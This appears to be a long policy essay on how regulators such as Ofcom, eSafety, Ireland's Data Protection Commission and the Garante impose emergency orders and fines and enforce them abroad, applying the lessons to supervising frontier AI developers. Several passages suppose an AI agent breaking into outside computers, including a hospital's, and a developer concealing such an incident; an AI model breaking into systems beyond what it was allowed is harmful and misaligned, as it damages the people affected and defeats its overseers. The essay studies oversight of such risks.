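- Some platforms restricted or checked accounts whose owners had raised their stated age to 16 around the time the law took effect.
- Another introduced age checks for users who tried to change their date of birth.
- Some had made it hard for parents to report a child's account, and removed part of the paperwork.

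These improvements are real but modest, and eSafety got them without going to court. After a 37% fall, 63% of the children who had accounts still had one. A company trying to comply would probably have noticed before the regulator did that a child could retake its age test until it gave the wrong answer. When Inman Grant spoke, eSafety had not decided whether any platform was taking reasonable steps.

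When asked why there had been no fines, the eSafety Commissioner replied that "we do not have a fine-issuing button", because eSafety has to prove a systematic failure in court. That requirement makes negotiation look more attractive. Her office had just finished a three-year case against X over unanswered questions, so the alternative to an imperfect fix in May was perhaps a judgment in 2029. By May, eSafety had also hired outside lawyers, which presumably made the platforms more attentive.

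### What a regulator has to prove before acting early

| Measure | Who decides | What the regulator has to show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante's emergency order | The president, then the board | A case too urgent to wait for a board meeting | It lapses if the board does not confirm it within a month |
| Urgent measure under the GDPR | Any national authority concerned | An urgent need to protect people's rights | Up to three months |
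| Irish court application | The High Court | An urgent need to protect people's rights | As the court orders |
| Interim business disruption measure in Britain | A court | A likely breach, and harm too serious to leave until the investigation ends | As the court orders |

Britain's test is the hardest to meet. A court can grant a business disruption measure only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to ask for blocking orders routinely, because they could affect freedom of expression.

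The law also makes it easy for a company to avoid a court order, because Ofcom can start the court process only while a breach is continuing. X's announcement of 15 January therefore probably made an urgent order harder to get, even though the limits on Grok turned out not to work fully.

Ofcom has since suggested five changes (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Its head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths, set them out in a letter of 6 October to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was reviewing the Online Safety Act.

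Some sites block British users or go offline when Ofcom investigates, and could reopen the following week. Ofcom would like to obtain orders against such sites even after the breach has stopped, in case they reopen.

**Orders for unpaid fines.** Ofcom cannot currently ask a court to disrupt a service that now obeys the law but has not paid its fine. Most of the companies it has fined have not paid.

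Ofcom says an interim order saves little time, because showing a likely breach takes about as much evidence as a full order does. It suggested lowering the threshold, so that grounds to suspect a breach would be enough if the case is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest.

When a blocked site reappears at a new address with the same content, Ofcom would be able to add that address to the order without returning to court.

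Even with the other four changes, a court would have to approve each order, which takes time. Griffiths suggested that Ofcom might be given its own power to require a company to take urgent steps, with suitable limits and safeguards.

The last proposal would probably do the most good. With it, Ofcom could have told X on 12 January to switch off image editing by the Grok account until X could show that its safeguards worked. The rest of the site would have kept running, and preventing users from undressing strangers in images would have had little effect on anyone's freedom of expression.

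The lower threshold is riskier. Suspicion is a reasonable basis for turning off one feature for a week, but a poor one for blocking a whole social network on which millions of people talk about politics. "The public interest" is also a much vaguer test than harm to individuals. It would be better to require stronger evidence for orders that shut down more.

### Whether these tools could stop an AI model

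Regulators' tools work best on a model that runs on its developer's computers. Italy used a data protection order to make ChatGPT unavailable nationwide, and a British court could order internet providers to block a chatbot that was breaking the Online Safety Act. Neither order would work on a model whose weights are free to download, because no order can retrieve the copies. A regulator would have to act before the release, when nobody has been harmed and there is no continuing breach, which the British test requires. Ofcom's proposed advance orders would not fill this gap, since they are for services that have already broken the rules.

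Only data protection authorities have interrupted training so far, by restricting the data developers could use. This approach does little to address concerns about what a model can do, since a model can learn to break into computers without training on anyone's social media posts.

Stopping the training run would be fairly easy technically, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can continue later from the latest copy. But the British, Irish and Italian powers lack a legal ground for ordering a halt based on the danger of the model rather than the data that went into it.

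The older tools are weakest when a developer uses a model only internally. A model that works only for its developer's staff has no British customers for a court to cut off, and no posts for eSafety to remove. The AI Office's market powers have the same limitation. An AI agent can also finish a break-in within an hour, so a regulator that had to prove a continuing breach would fail, even though the same model might break in again later that day.

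After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a supervisor would want to order the developer to disconnect the model from the internet, as Pandit suggested, and to cancel its agents' passwords and preserve the logs. The developer could do all of this without deleting the model or closing its other products. It could agree to the steps in an undertaking, as X did in Ireland, and most developers probably would if the supervisor could otherwise impose them the same day. The supervisor would also need to see the logs afterwards, because it is hard to tell from outside a company whether a model is disconnected.

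### When an order is wrong

The Italian ban gives some idea of how a stoppage affects users. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy with output in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading the ban. The same order today would do more damage, because companies now build these models into their own products and cannot replace them in two days.

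If a regulator interrupted a training run, a developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $4.8 million for each day they stood idle. A little over three days would cost as much as the Garante's fine. The developer could reduce the loss by giving the chips other work, but it could not recover the time if a competitor kept training. If the regulator covers only one country, that competitor may be in a country with no such regulator.

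A mistaken order can also make people less safe. Network defenders use the same models as attackers, and switching off a model during a security emergency could leave the defenders worse off. Overusing these orders would do harm more slowly, because if every honest report leads to a shutdown, developers will find reasons to call the next incident minor.

The regulator bears few of these costs. When a private company asks an English court for an interim injunction, it normally has to promise to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. Courts usually excuse public bodies that are enforcing the law, because a small regulator that risked a bill for hundreds of millions would never dare to act. Without that promise, the checks on a regulator have to come from somewhere else.

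Two features of the Italian procedure would help. The president's order would have lapsed without the board's approval, and within two weeks OpenAI had a list of what it needed to do to get the order suspended. An AI supervisor's urgent orders could similarly expire after a few days unless a judge extended them, and state from the start the conditions for lifting them. If there is evidence that one of a model's agents has broken into somebody's computers, suspicion is enough to justify taking all that model's agents offline for three days, because the interruption would do relatively little harm. Before withdrawing a model that hospitals use every day, the supervisor should have to persuade the judge that a narrower order would fail.

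## Imposing fines and collecting them

By April 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had collected about half a cent of every euro it had imposed in fines since 2020.

| Year of decision | Imposed | Collected by April 2026 | Largest unpaid fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €0.8m | €0.8m | None |
| 2021 | €225.3m | €0.3m | WhatsApp, €225m |
| 2022 | €1,077.6m | €17.6m | Meta (Instagram), €405m |
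| 2023 | €1,551.8m | €1.3m | Meta (Facebook), €1.2bn |
| 2024 | €652.1m | €0.04m | LinkedIn, €310m |
| 2025 | €530.8m | €0.1m | TikTok, €530m |
| Total | €4,038.3m | €20.1m | |

Small organisations mostly paid the fines on the Data Protection Commission's own list. Tusla, the Irish state's child and family agency, paid three fines in full, as did several councils and a credit union that owed €5,000. Excluding the large platforms, those fined owed about €3.3 million and paid €2.6 million. The platforms owed €4.03 billion and paid €17.45 million, which consisted of a €17 million fine on Meta and a €450,000 fine on Twitter for reporting a breach late.

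The gap between fines imposed and fines collected has since grown. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data. By November Google was challenging the fine in court, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). Foxe's *Small fraction of €3.26 billion fines levied by Data Commissioner* reported that the commission had collected €19.9 million by the end of October 2024. On 22 September 2026, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put total fines at about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid. In almost two years, the commission had added more than €1 billion in fines and collected roughly €0.2 million.

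### The route from decision to payment

Niamh Sweeney, one of the three Irish commissioners, described the main legal steps at a conference, according to Bracy (2026), in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*. A large fine can go through all of these:

1. The company has 28 days to appeal. It also has three months to seek judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the commission acted lawfully and fairly.
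2. An appeal blocks collection until the court has ruled. Once a court has confirmed the fine, the company has 28 days to pay.
3. The Irish judge can refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg and wait for the answer.
4. If the European Data Protection Board settled a dispute between national authorities in the case, the company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. Either side can appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law.

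WhatsApp's €225 million fine shows how long the last step can take. Other authorities had objected to the Irish draft, and the Board required the commission to increase the fine. WhatsApp sued the Board. In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the case without considering its merits, ruling that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and sent the case back, so after more than four years the EU courts had decided only that WhatsApp could sue the Board (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release on *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026).

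The commission has said that many of its other fines depend on this case, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* (Healy and Hunt, 2026) lists similar actions by Meta and WhatsApp connected with fines of €1.2 billion, €390 million and €5.5 million. These fines and the original €225 million add up to €1.82 billion, or 45% of the total on the commission's April list.

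The regulator replies that fair procedure takes time. Sweeney said Ireland's common-law courts look closely at whether a regulator has treated a company fairly, which makes them slower than courts in much of Europe. Thirteen of the commission's 15 completed large inquiries were in litigation, and she expected the resulting precedents to speed up later cases. The Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases* reports that Des Hogan, another commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that the platforms had "very well-resourced legal teams" and asked whether the state wanted to field similar ones. He accepted that courts would overturn some decisions. The commission does not regard any of the fines as uncollectable.

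That is a good reason to let companies appeal, and Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI shows that regulators do lose, but it is a weaker reason to let a company keep the money in the meantime. When the European Commission fines a company under competition law, it must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while it appeals, and the Rome court demanded a similar guarantee from OpenAI. Ireland could require a guarantee for every fine above, say, €10 million, and charge interest if the company loses. A company with a real defence could still appeal, but delaying payment would no longer save it money.

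Irish appeals can also move faster than the WhatsApp case suggests. TikTok appealed against its €530 million fine on 27 May 2025. About a year later, the High Court upheld the commission's findings and left the fine standing, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. The court gave a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June 2026. By late September the commission had received barely €20 million in total, so TikTok had not yet paid.

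### The years before the decision

The inquiries are slow too. These are some of the largest:

| Company and subject | Fine | Inquiry opened | Decision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, leaked user data | €265m | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users | €225m | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 |
| Meta, transfers to the United States | €1.2bn | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 |
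| TikTok, transfers to China | €530m | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 |
| Meta, legal basis for advertising | €390m | May 2018 | December 2022 | 55 |
| Meta, security breach | €251m | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 |
| Google, location data | €403m | February 2020 | September 2026 | 79 |

The Google inquiry covered conduct up to 4 February 2020, and the decision came more than six and a half years later. The complaints went back to 2018, and Google had already made several changes to how it handled user data, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The commission nevertheless gave the company six months to bring its processing into line with the GDPR.

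The EU has tried to shorten this stage with a regulation on GDPR procedure, adopted at the end of 2025. It covers cases opened after 2 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months, extendable once by up to 12 months for complex cases, according to Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR enforcement*. Straightforward cases have a limit of 12 months. The time runs from when the lead authority confirms that the case is its own until it sends the other authorities a draft decision, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints*. Early in a complex case, the lead authority must also send them a summary of the key issues, which should bring out disagreements before it drafts a full decision.

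TikTok's case would have gone faster under such a limit. Even with the full extension, the commission would have had to send its fellow regulators a draft by about December 2023, but it sent one in February 2025. In the WhatsApp case, however, the draft was ready after 24 months, within the extended limit. The regulation sets no deadline for the courts, and WhatsApp still had not paid almost eight years after the inquiry began.

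It also lets authorities close a complaint early if the company has stopped the violation, although the person who complained can object. That will clear minor cases out of the queue, but companies could learn that they can try something doubtful and drop it when somebody complains.

### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Ofcom had collected even less money, because most of its debtors have nothing in Britain to seize and can ignore their fines. Ireland's debtors have buildings, bank accounts and thousands of employees in Dublin, but use lawyers to delay payment.

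By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, according to Griffiths. Two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on 20 October. The political site Guido Fawkes reported that she had admitted companies had paid "just two of the eleven fines" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*). The letter indicates that eleven was the number of companies fined, several of them more than once. Of the nine that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were carrying on as before.

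The rate of payment in October was low partly because many of the fines were recent, though some companies had missed their deadlines. In March the government counted only eight fines on five providers, worth £2 million. One provider had paid, one was appealing, and the other three still had time to pay, according to Lloyd (2026), in *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom imposed the other 23 fines over the next seven months.

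Many of Ofcom's fines are against pornography sites. It fined AVS £1 million, and in July it fined the operator of Fapello.com £630,000 (McGrady, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*, 2026). It has also fined 4chan, an American message board that refuses to pay. By the end of June, Ofcom had imposed fines totalling £6.1 million on nine companies that were based abroad or did not state where they were based (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

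Ofcom refused to tell the person who made that request how much of the money it had received, because the Communications Act restricts what it can disclose about individual businesses. Parliament should change that rule for fines. Ofcom already publishes each fined company's name and the size of its fine, and a public list of unpaid fines would warn advertisers and payment companies when a company they deal with has not paid.

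Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue if they don't. Ofcom could get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. It would probably collect the fine eventually, but the Irish record suggests that a platform would spend several years in court first.

### Meta's challenge to worldwide revenue

In October 2026, without waiting for a large fine, Meta asked the High Court in London to limit how Ofcom calculates both its maximum fines and the annual fees that pay for its online safety work. *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the two sides' arguments over a day and a half of hearings.

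For a large company, the maximum fine depends on its "qualifying worldwide revenue", which Ofcom had to define. Meta argues that Ofcom's definition is too broad, and that fines and fees should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. It also objects to how Ofcom calculates a penalty when several companies in a group are jointly liable. Its lawyer told the court that companies such as Meta could pay "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs", though the Act covers a great many services.

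Ofcom replied that the rules set only the maximum fine, and that it would decide the actual amount in each case. Alexandros Antoniou, an academic lawyer, thought the broadest part of Meta's challenge would be hard to sustain.

The maximum fine depends heavily on whether the cap is based on worldwide or British revenue. If a company earns £120 billion a year worldwide and 5% of it in Britain, 10% of its worldwide revenue is £12 billion, while 10% of its British revenue is £600 million. Meta's argument about fees has some merit, because a regulator's running costs have little to do with a company's sales in other countries. Its argument about fines is weaker, because a company's decision about whether to fund a safety team usually affects users everywhere, and the executives who make it will compare the fine with the company's whole budget.

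A cap based on local sales would be an even worse way to limit fines for frontier AI developers. If a developer's agent breaks into a British hospital's computers, the harm does not depend on how many subscriptions the company sells in Britain, and an internal research model has no sales there.

### What a late fine costs

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. If a company thinks only about money, a fine deters it when the expected cost is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. The expected cost is the chance of a finding that survives appeal, multiplied by the fine, and reduced because the company pays later:

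expected cost = chance × fine ÷ (1 + annual return)^years

The annual return is what a company can earn on the money while it waits to pay the fine. Suppose a company will gain €500 million from using data unlawfully and faces a possible fine of €1 billion. It can earn 10% a year on its money and pays no interest on the fine. These figures are invented, but WhatsApp has gone roughly eight years without paying since its inquiry began.

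| | Pays after 8 years | Pays after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of a finding that survives | €187m | €331m |
| 80% chance of a finding that survives | €373m | €661m |

With a 40% chance of a finding and an eight-year wait, a €1 billion fine, twice the company's gain, costs it €187 million on average in today's money and leaves it €313 million ahead. The regulator would need a fine of about €2.7 billion to deter the company by size alone. In this example, neither doubling the chance of a finding nor cutting the wait to two years is enough on its own, but doing both would make the €1 billion fine large enough to deter the company.

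The most uncertain figure is the chance that a regulator will find a violation, because nobody knows how many go undiscovered. A company that is good at hiding its violations might reasonably put its own chance at 5%. The gain from delaying payment is easier to remove. If the fine grew by 10% a year until the company paid, an eight-year wait would save it nothing, and the expected cost at a 40% chance would be €400 million.

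The formula leaves out everything a company loses apart from the fine itself, which may be the larger part.

### Whether unpaid fines have any effect

A fine can hurt a company before it is paid, though critics of the Irish commission sometimes treat an unpaid fine as no punishment at all. A company normally has to record the likely payment as a cost in its accounts once the payment is more likely than not and the company can estimate it. This lowers its reported profit years before it pays and gives shareholders a reason to ask about the fine. But the company's own managers make the estimate, and if they think they will win the appeal, they can usually leave the reported profit unchanged and mention the case in a note to the accounts.

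An order to change a product can cost a company far more than the accompanying fine. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok, it also ordered the company to suspend the transfers that let staff in China see European users' data. The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026) reports that TikTok's lawyers told the court the order would cost the company $3 billion. That is about five times the fine. TikTok had an incentive to give the court a high figure, but it fought the order hard, which suggests that the order mattered to it.

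It also got the order delayed. The High Court froze the order in November 2025 while the case ran, and the Supreme Court dismissed the commission's appeal against the freeze on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*. But the Supreme Court confirmed that a company needs a strong case to obtain such a freeze, as Matheson's *Raising the bar* explained, so the next company may find it harder to get one. The High Court ruled in June and told the commission to reconsider the suspension. The fine and the order were still unsettled nearly five years after the inquiry opened.

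An order can change a product while the company is still refusing to pay a fine. Sweeney said that requiring such changes often achieves more than a fine, and gave the example of Instagram and TikTok having to make the accounts of under-18s private by default. The two companies also had to send the commission reports until it was satisfied. Their fines, €405 million and €345 million, were still under appeal in April 2026. The commission was not responsible for all of the change, because TikTok had made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private in January 2021, eight months before the Irish inquiry began.

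Ofcom has had similar results with smaller firms. It says the pornography provider it fined in September introduced age checks. In August, after Ofcom had begun examining sites with material about suicide, self-harm and violence, seven sites blocked British users and two added age checks without waiting for a fine (Howse, 2026, *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny*).

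An Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties took effect, as the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in the committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Nine months is a short period, though, and children spend most of their time on large platforms that Ofcom has barely begun to fine.

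**Lawsuits.** A regulator's findings can help people who sue for compensation, and the sums can be very large. A British collective action against Meta over the use of personal data covers 46 million Facebook users, according to Law360's *Meta Tries To Trim Facebook Users' UK Class Action*. An award of only £10 each would total £460 million. That claim rests on competition law, so it could start without a privacy fine. When claimants do rely on a regulator's decision, the company will ask the judge to wait for its appeal against that decision.

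Publicity is the hardest effect of a fine to measure. It probably matters most when newspapers first report a fine of €1.2 billion and few readers expect it to be still unpaid three years later. When the regulator announces a second record fine, readers may remember that the first went unpaid for years.

### Fines for companies that are in a hurry

Frontier AI developers have more to gain from speed than the platforms did. A social network that delays a feature loses some advertising revenue, but a developer that releases its model three months after a competitor may lose customers who build their products on the competitor's model and stay with it. Some developers also expect their models to speed up their own research, which would allow a lead to grow.

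Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. Suppose the developer's next model will earn $500 million a month after costs. Cutting safety tests short to release it three months early would then be worth $1.5 billion, so the maximum fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain and immediate. With the 40% chance and eight-year delay from the earlier example, the fine's expected cost is only $224 million in today's money.

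Ofcom's cap of 10% of revenue would allow a fine of up to $4 billion, which would deter this company if the fine were likely and fairly quick. If the fine had only a 40% chance of being collected, and only after eight years, its expected value today would be about $750 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer has heavier duties. A penalty of that size can embarrass a large developer but will not affect its schedule.

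A fast-growing developer may also discount later payments more heavily. If it expects a dollar spent on chips now to return 30% a year, a 40% chance of a $1.2 billion fine in eight years is equivalent to a cost of about $59 million today. Its managers may also doubt that the company will still exist in its present form by then, which would lower the figure further.

The European system for AI models avoids some of Ireland's problems. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, linked the GDPR's limited deterrence to its reliance on national authorities, and noted that the AI Office has sole charge of the rules on general-purpose models. A developer therefore cannot delay a case by arguing about which country should lead it. The Commission's fines do not have to be confirmed by an Irish court, and challenging a fine in Luxembourg does not automatically suspend payment.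 An AI supervisor elsewhere could copy those features, add interest on unpaid fines, and ask for a court deadline of perhaps a year.

If the cap is too low, none of this makes a fine larger than the company's gain from the breach. When a breach has saved a company time, the supervisor could impose an equal delay. If the developer skipped three months of required tests, an order could hold back its next release for three months. Nobody would have to estimate the company's profits, and the order would matter as much to a company with $40 billion in revenue as to one with $40 million. The remedy would be severe, since competitors would keep working and innocent customers would have to wait. It should therefore require a court's approval and apply only to serious and deliberate breaches. The decision would also have to come within months, because after six years the model will be obsolete.

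High fines also give a developer a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident that only its own staff know about, because it could lose billions by reporting it. The penalty for hiding a break-in should therefore be much larger than the penalty for the break-in itself, and a company that reports within the deadline and hands over its logs should get a generous reduction.

A fine cannot take more than a company has, which the economist Steven Shavell described in 1986 as the problem of the "judgment-proof" defendant. Ofcom's smallest debtors are a mild example, and a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue is a more dangerous one. If its model could cause $50 billion of damage and the company is worth $2 billion, it has no financial reason to consider the other $48 billion. The supervisor could require such a company to carry insurance or deposit money before it trains the model,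 but no insurer is likely to cover the whole amount, and the supervisor would still need to inspect the company.

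## Enforcing against companies based in another country

A British fine on an American website can be valid under British law but unenforceable in America. A regulator's power over a foreign company depends on three separate questions: whether the law is written to cover the company, whether a court will order it to act abroad, and whether a court where the company keeps its money and staff will enforce the order. Recent cases have produced different combinations of answers.

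| Case | Does the law cover the company? | Will a court order acts abroad? | Will a foreign court enforce the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety v X Corp (2024) | Yes | No, in an interim ruling | No, according to both sides' experts |
| Clearview AI and the Information Commissioner | No in 2023, yes in 2025 | Not decided | Not decided |
| 4chan v Ofcom (2026) | Yes, according to Ofcom | Not decided | Not decided, though the judge hinted at no |

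### The stabbing video on X

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Sydney, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day eSafety sent X a removal notice listing 65 posts. Some other platforms took the video down entirely. X agreed only to hide the posts from people with Australian internet addresses, so Australians using VPNs could still see them. eSafety asked the Federal Court of Australia to make X hide the posts worldwide.

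Justice Kennett granted a temporary order on 22 April, when X's lawyer had only just received the papers. On 13 May, after full argument, he refused to extend it. He had no doubt that the Online Safety Act applied to X, since the Act expressly covers conduct outside Australia. He also agreed with eSafety that "removal" means hiding a post from everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs.

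eSafety lost on the words "all reasonable steps". The judge accepted that X could easily have justified deleting the posts, and that doing so would have broken no American law. But he decided that the Act did not require a worldwide block. Courts assume that a parliament respects the comity of nations, the principle that each country leaves certain matters to the others, unless it clearly says otherwise. What X shows a user in another country is normally a matter for that country's government.

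Both sides' experts on American law agreed that no American court would enforce the order. The judge said that courts rightly hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce. When eSafety suggested that an unenforceable order might still educate or deter, he replied that it might be doubted whether X could be educated or deterred.

eSafety dropped the case on 5 June, as the Federal Court of Australia's file shows. The ruling on worldwide removal therefore comes from an urgent hearing and a weekend's thought, and a later court might disagree. Parliament could also supply the clear words that the judge could not find.

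Limiting a block to Australia leaves the video available in other countries. In July 2024 a British teenager searched X for it shortly before leaving home to murder three girls in Southport. Nobody can show that the video influenced him, and he could have found it elsewhere even if X had blocked it worldwide.

An order to switch off an AI model raises the same problem, because one set of servers may serve users in fifty countries. Australia would have a good claim to order a developer to keep its AI agents out of Australian computers, wherever the developer's servers are, but a much weaker claim to order it to withdraw the model from customers in Brazil. If lawmakers want the supervisor to be able to order a withdrawal abroad in an emergency, they should say so explicitly in the law.

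### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public web pages and lets its customers search them for a match, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. Its customers are mainly police and security agencies. In 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Court Upholds Most of Enforcement Against Clearview AI* (2025), and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, arguing that the commissioner had no jurisdiction.

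In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed with Clearview. It ruled that the company's work fell outside the scope of EU law, and therefore outside the GDPR (Faegre Drinker, 2025), because its customers were foreign governments carrying out their own policing and security work.

Two years later, the Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It found that Clearview's activities were related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which is one of the grounds on which the law covers a foreign company. Selling to foreign police did not exempt it, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The case then went back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, so more than three years after the fine, the commissioner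 had established only a right to bring the case.

A regulator may establish jurisdiction over a foreign company and still not collect its fine. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview roughly €95 million between 2022 and 2024, and by late 2025 none had announced a payment. Clearview dismissed the Dutch decision as unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Personal liability might at least restrict where they travel.

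A lawsuit in Illinois did more to change Clearview's business. In May 2022 the company settled a claim under the state's biometric data law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies throughout the United States, a promise that an Illinois judge could enforce.

The ruling also helps only a little against AI developers who collect training data from abroad. Clearview's customers use its database to identify particular people. A language model developer gathers text that mentions people, usually without meaning to follow any of them, so it could argue that it isn't monitoring anybody. If the developer sells a chatbot in Britain, the commissioner doesn't need to win that argument, because offering a service to people there is enough for the law to apply.

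### 4chan v Ofcom

4chan says it has no staff, equipment or operations outside the United States, but Ofcom treated it as a matter for British regulation because of its audience. According to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), the site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of its users were British, and it used that figure to attract advertisers.

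In April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its assessment of the risk of illegal content. 4chan did not provide it. Ofcom fined the company £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks on pornography, according to Curcio (2026) in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

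4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and on an American law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* describes their further argument that Ofcom should have sent its orders through the legal assistance treaty between the US and the UK instead of by email. Kiwi Farms had blocked British users, and Ofcom had suspended its inquiry into that site.

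Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits, and he found that Ofcom qualified. The law's exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom was regulating the forums, not doing business with them. He wrote that the forums were using American courts to attack Ofcom rather than to defend themselves against it.

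The judge expressly took no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. He pointed out that 4chan could raise its constitutional objections if Ofcom ever tried to collect a fine in America. Each side can therefore describe the ruling as a victory, since it stopped the lawsuit against Ofcom but left 4chan's defence open.

The most useful part of that preview was the judge's remark that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, quoted it in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). He bolded that remark but not the condition that followed it, "if indeed Plaintiffs are correct in their constitutional claims". The judge did not say whether the plaintiffs' claims were correct.

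More important for AI, the opinion also says that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments, which impose punishments, even when those judgments are compatible with the Constitution. English courts follow a similar rule, so the obstacle is older and more general than the current dispute over free speech. An American court could refuse to collect a foreign fine on a developer whose AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, even though the fine would have nothing to do with speech. The hospital would have a better chance of enforcing a judgment for compensation, because compensation isn't a punishment. It could also sue the developer directly in California.

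Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the fine. Byrne called that an admission of defeat. That may be true of the fine, but Ofcom can still ask a British court to have 4chan blocked in Britain, and Byrne accepts that Britain has "the sovereign right to do that".

He also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and that only four, all his clients, refused to comply. He is not a neutral source, and Kiwi Farms blocked British users anyway. But if his count is roughly right, most small American sites complied or left the British market without a court enforcing the orders.

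### Pressure from Washington

Several American politicians want Congress to strengthen 4chan's position. The GRANITE Act would bar federal and state courts from enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a foreign censorship law, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). By October it was before both the House and the Senate. Byrne, quoted by Tsai, explained that a second bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also strip foreign regulators of immunity.

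In 2010 Congress passed a similar ban, which stopped American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fell short of First Amendment standards. Much of the GRANITE Act's ban would confirm what Judge Contreras thought courts would probably do anyway. The Act's bigger change would be to let Americans sue a foreign regulator first. Contreras's ruling prevented such suits, though he noted that Congress could allow them.

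Alexandersson (2026) writes in *GRANITE ACT* that those suits would produce a declaration that the demand is unenforceable in America, but no damages or seizure of foreign assets. He is sympathetic to the bill but expects it to help small sites much more than big platforms, whose European subsidiaries and assets would stay within reach of European authorities. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have Irish subsidiaries.

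The bill's effect on AI supervision would depend on what counts as a censorship law. A rule about what a chatbot may say on politics might well qualify, but a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours should not. A developer's lawyers could still try to argue that any forced disclosure is forced speech.

The American government has also acted without Congress:

- In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that single out American technology companies. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory.
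- Also in August 2025, the FTC's chairman warned American technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored them to satisfy the Online Safety Act or its European equivalent.
- In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write the EU's platform law. The others worked for campaign groups.

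The FTC's warning may worry companies most. The easiest way to comply abroad is to apply one strict policy in every country, and the warning makes that legally risky at home. The visa bans affect few people, but an official who wants to visit family or take a job in America may think about them before signing a decision.

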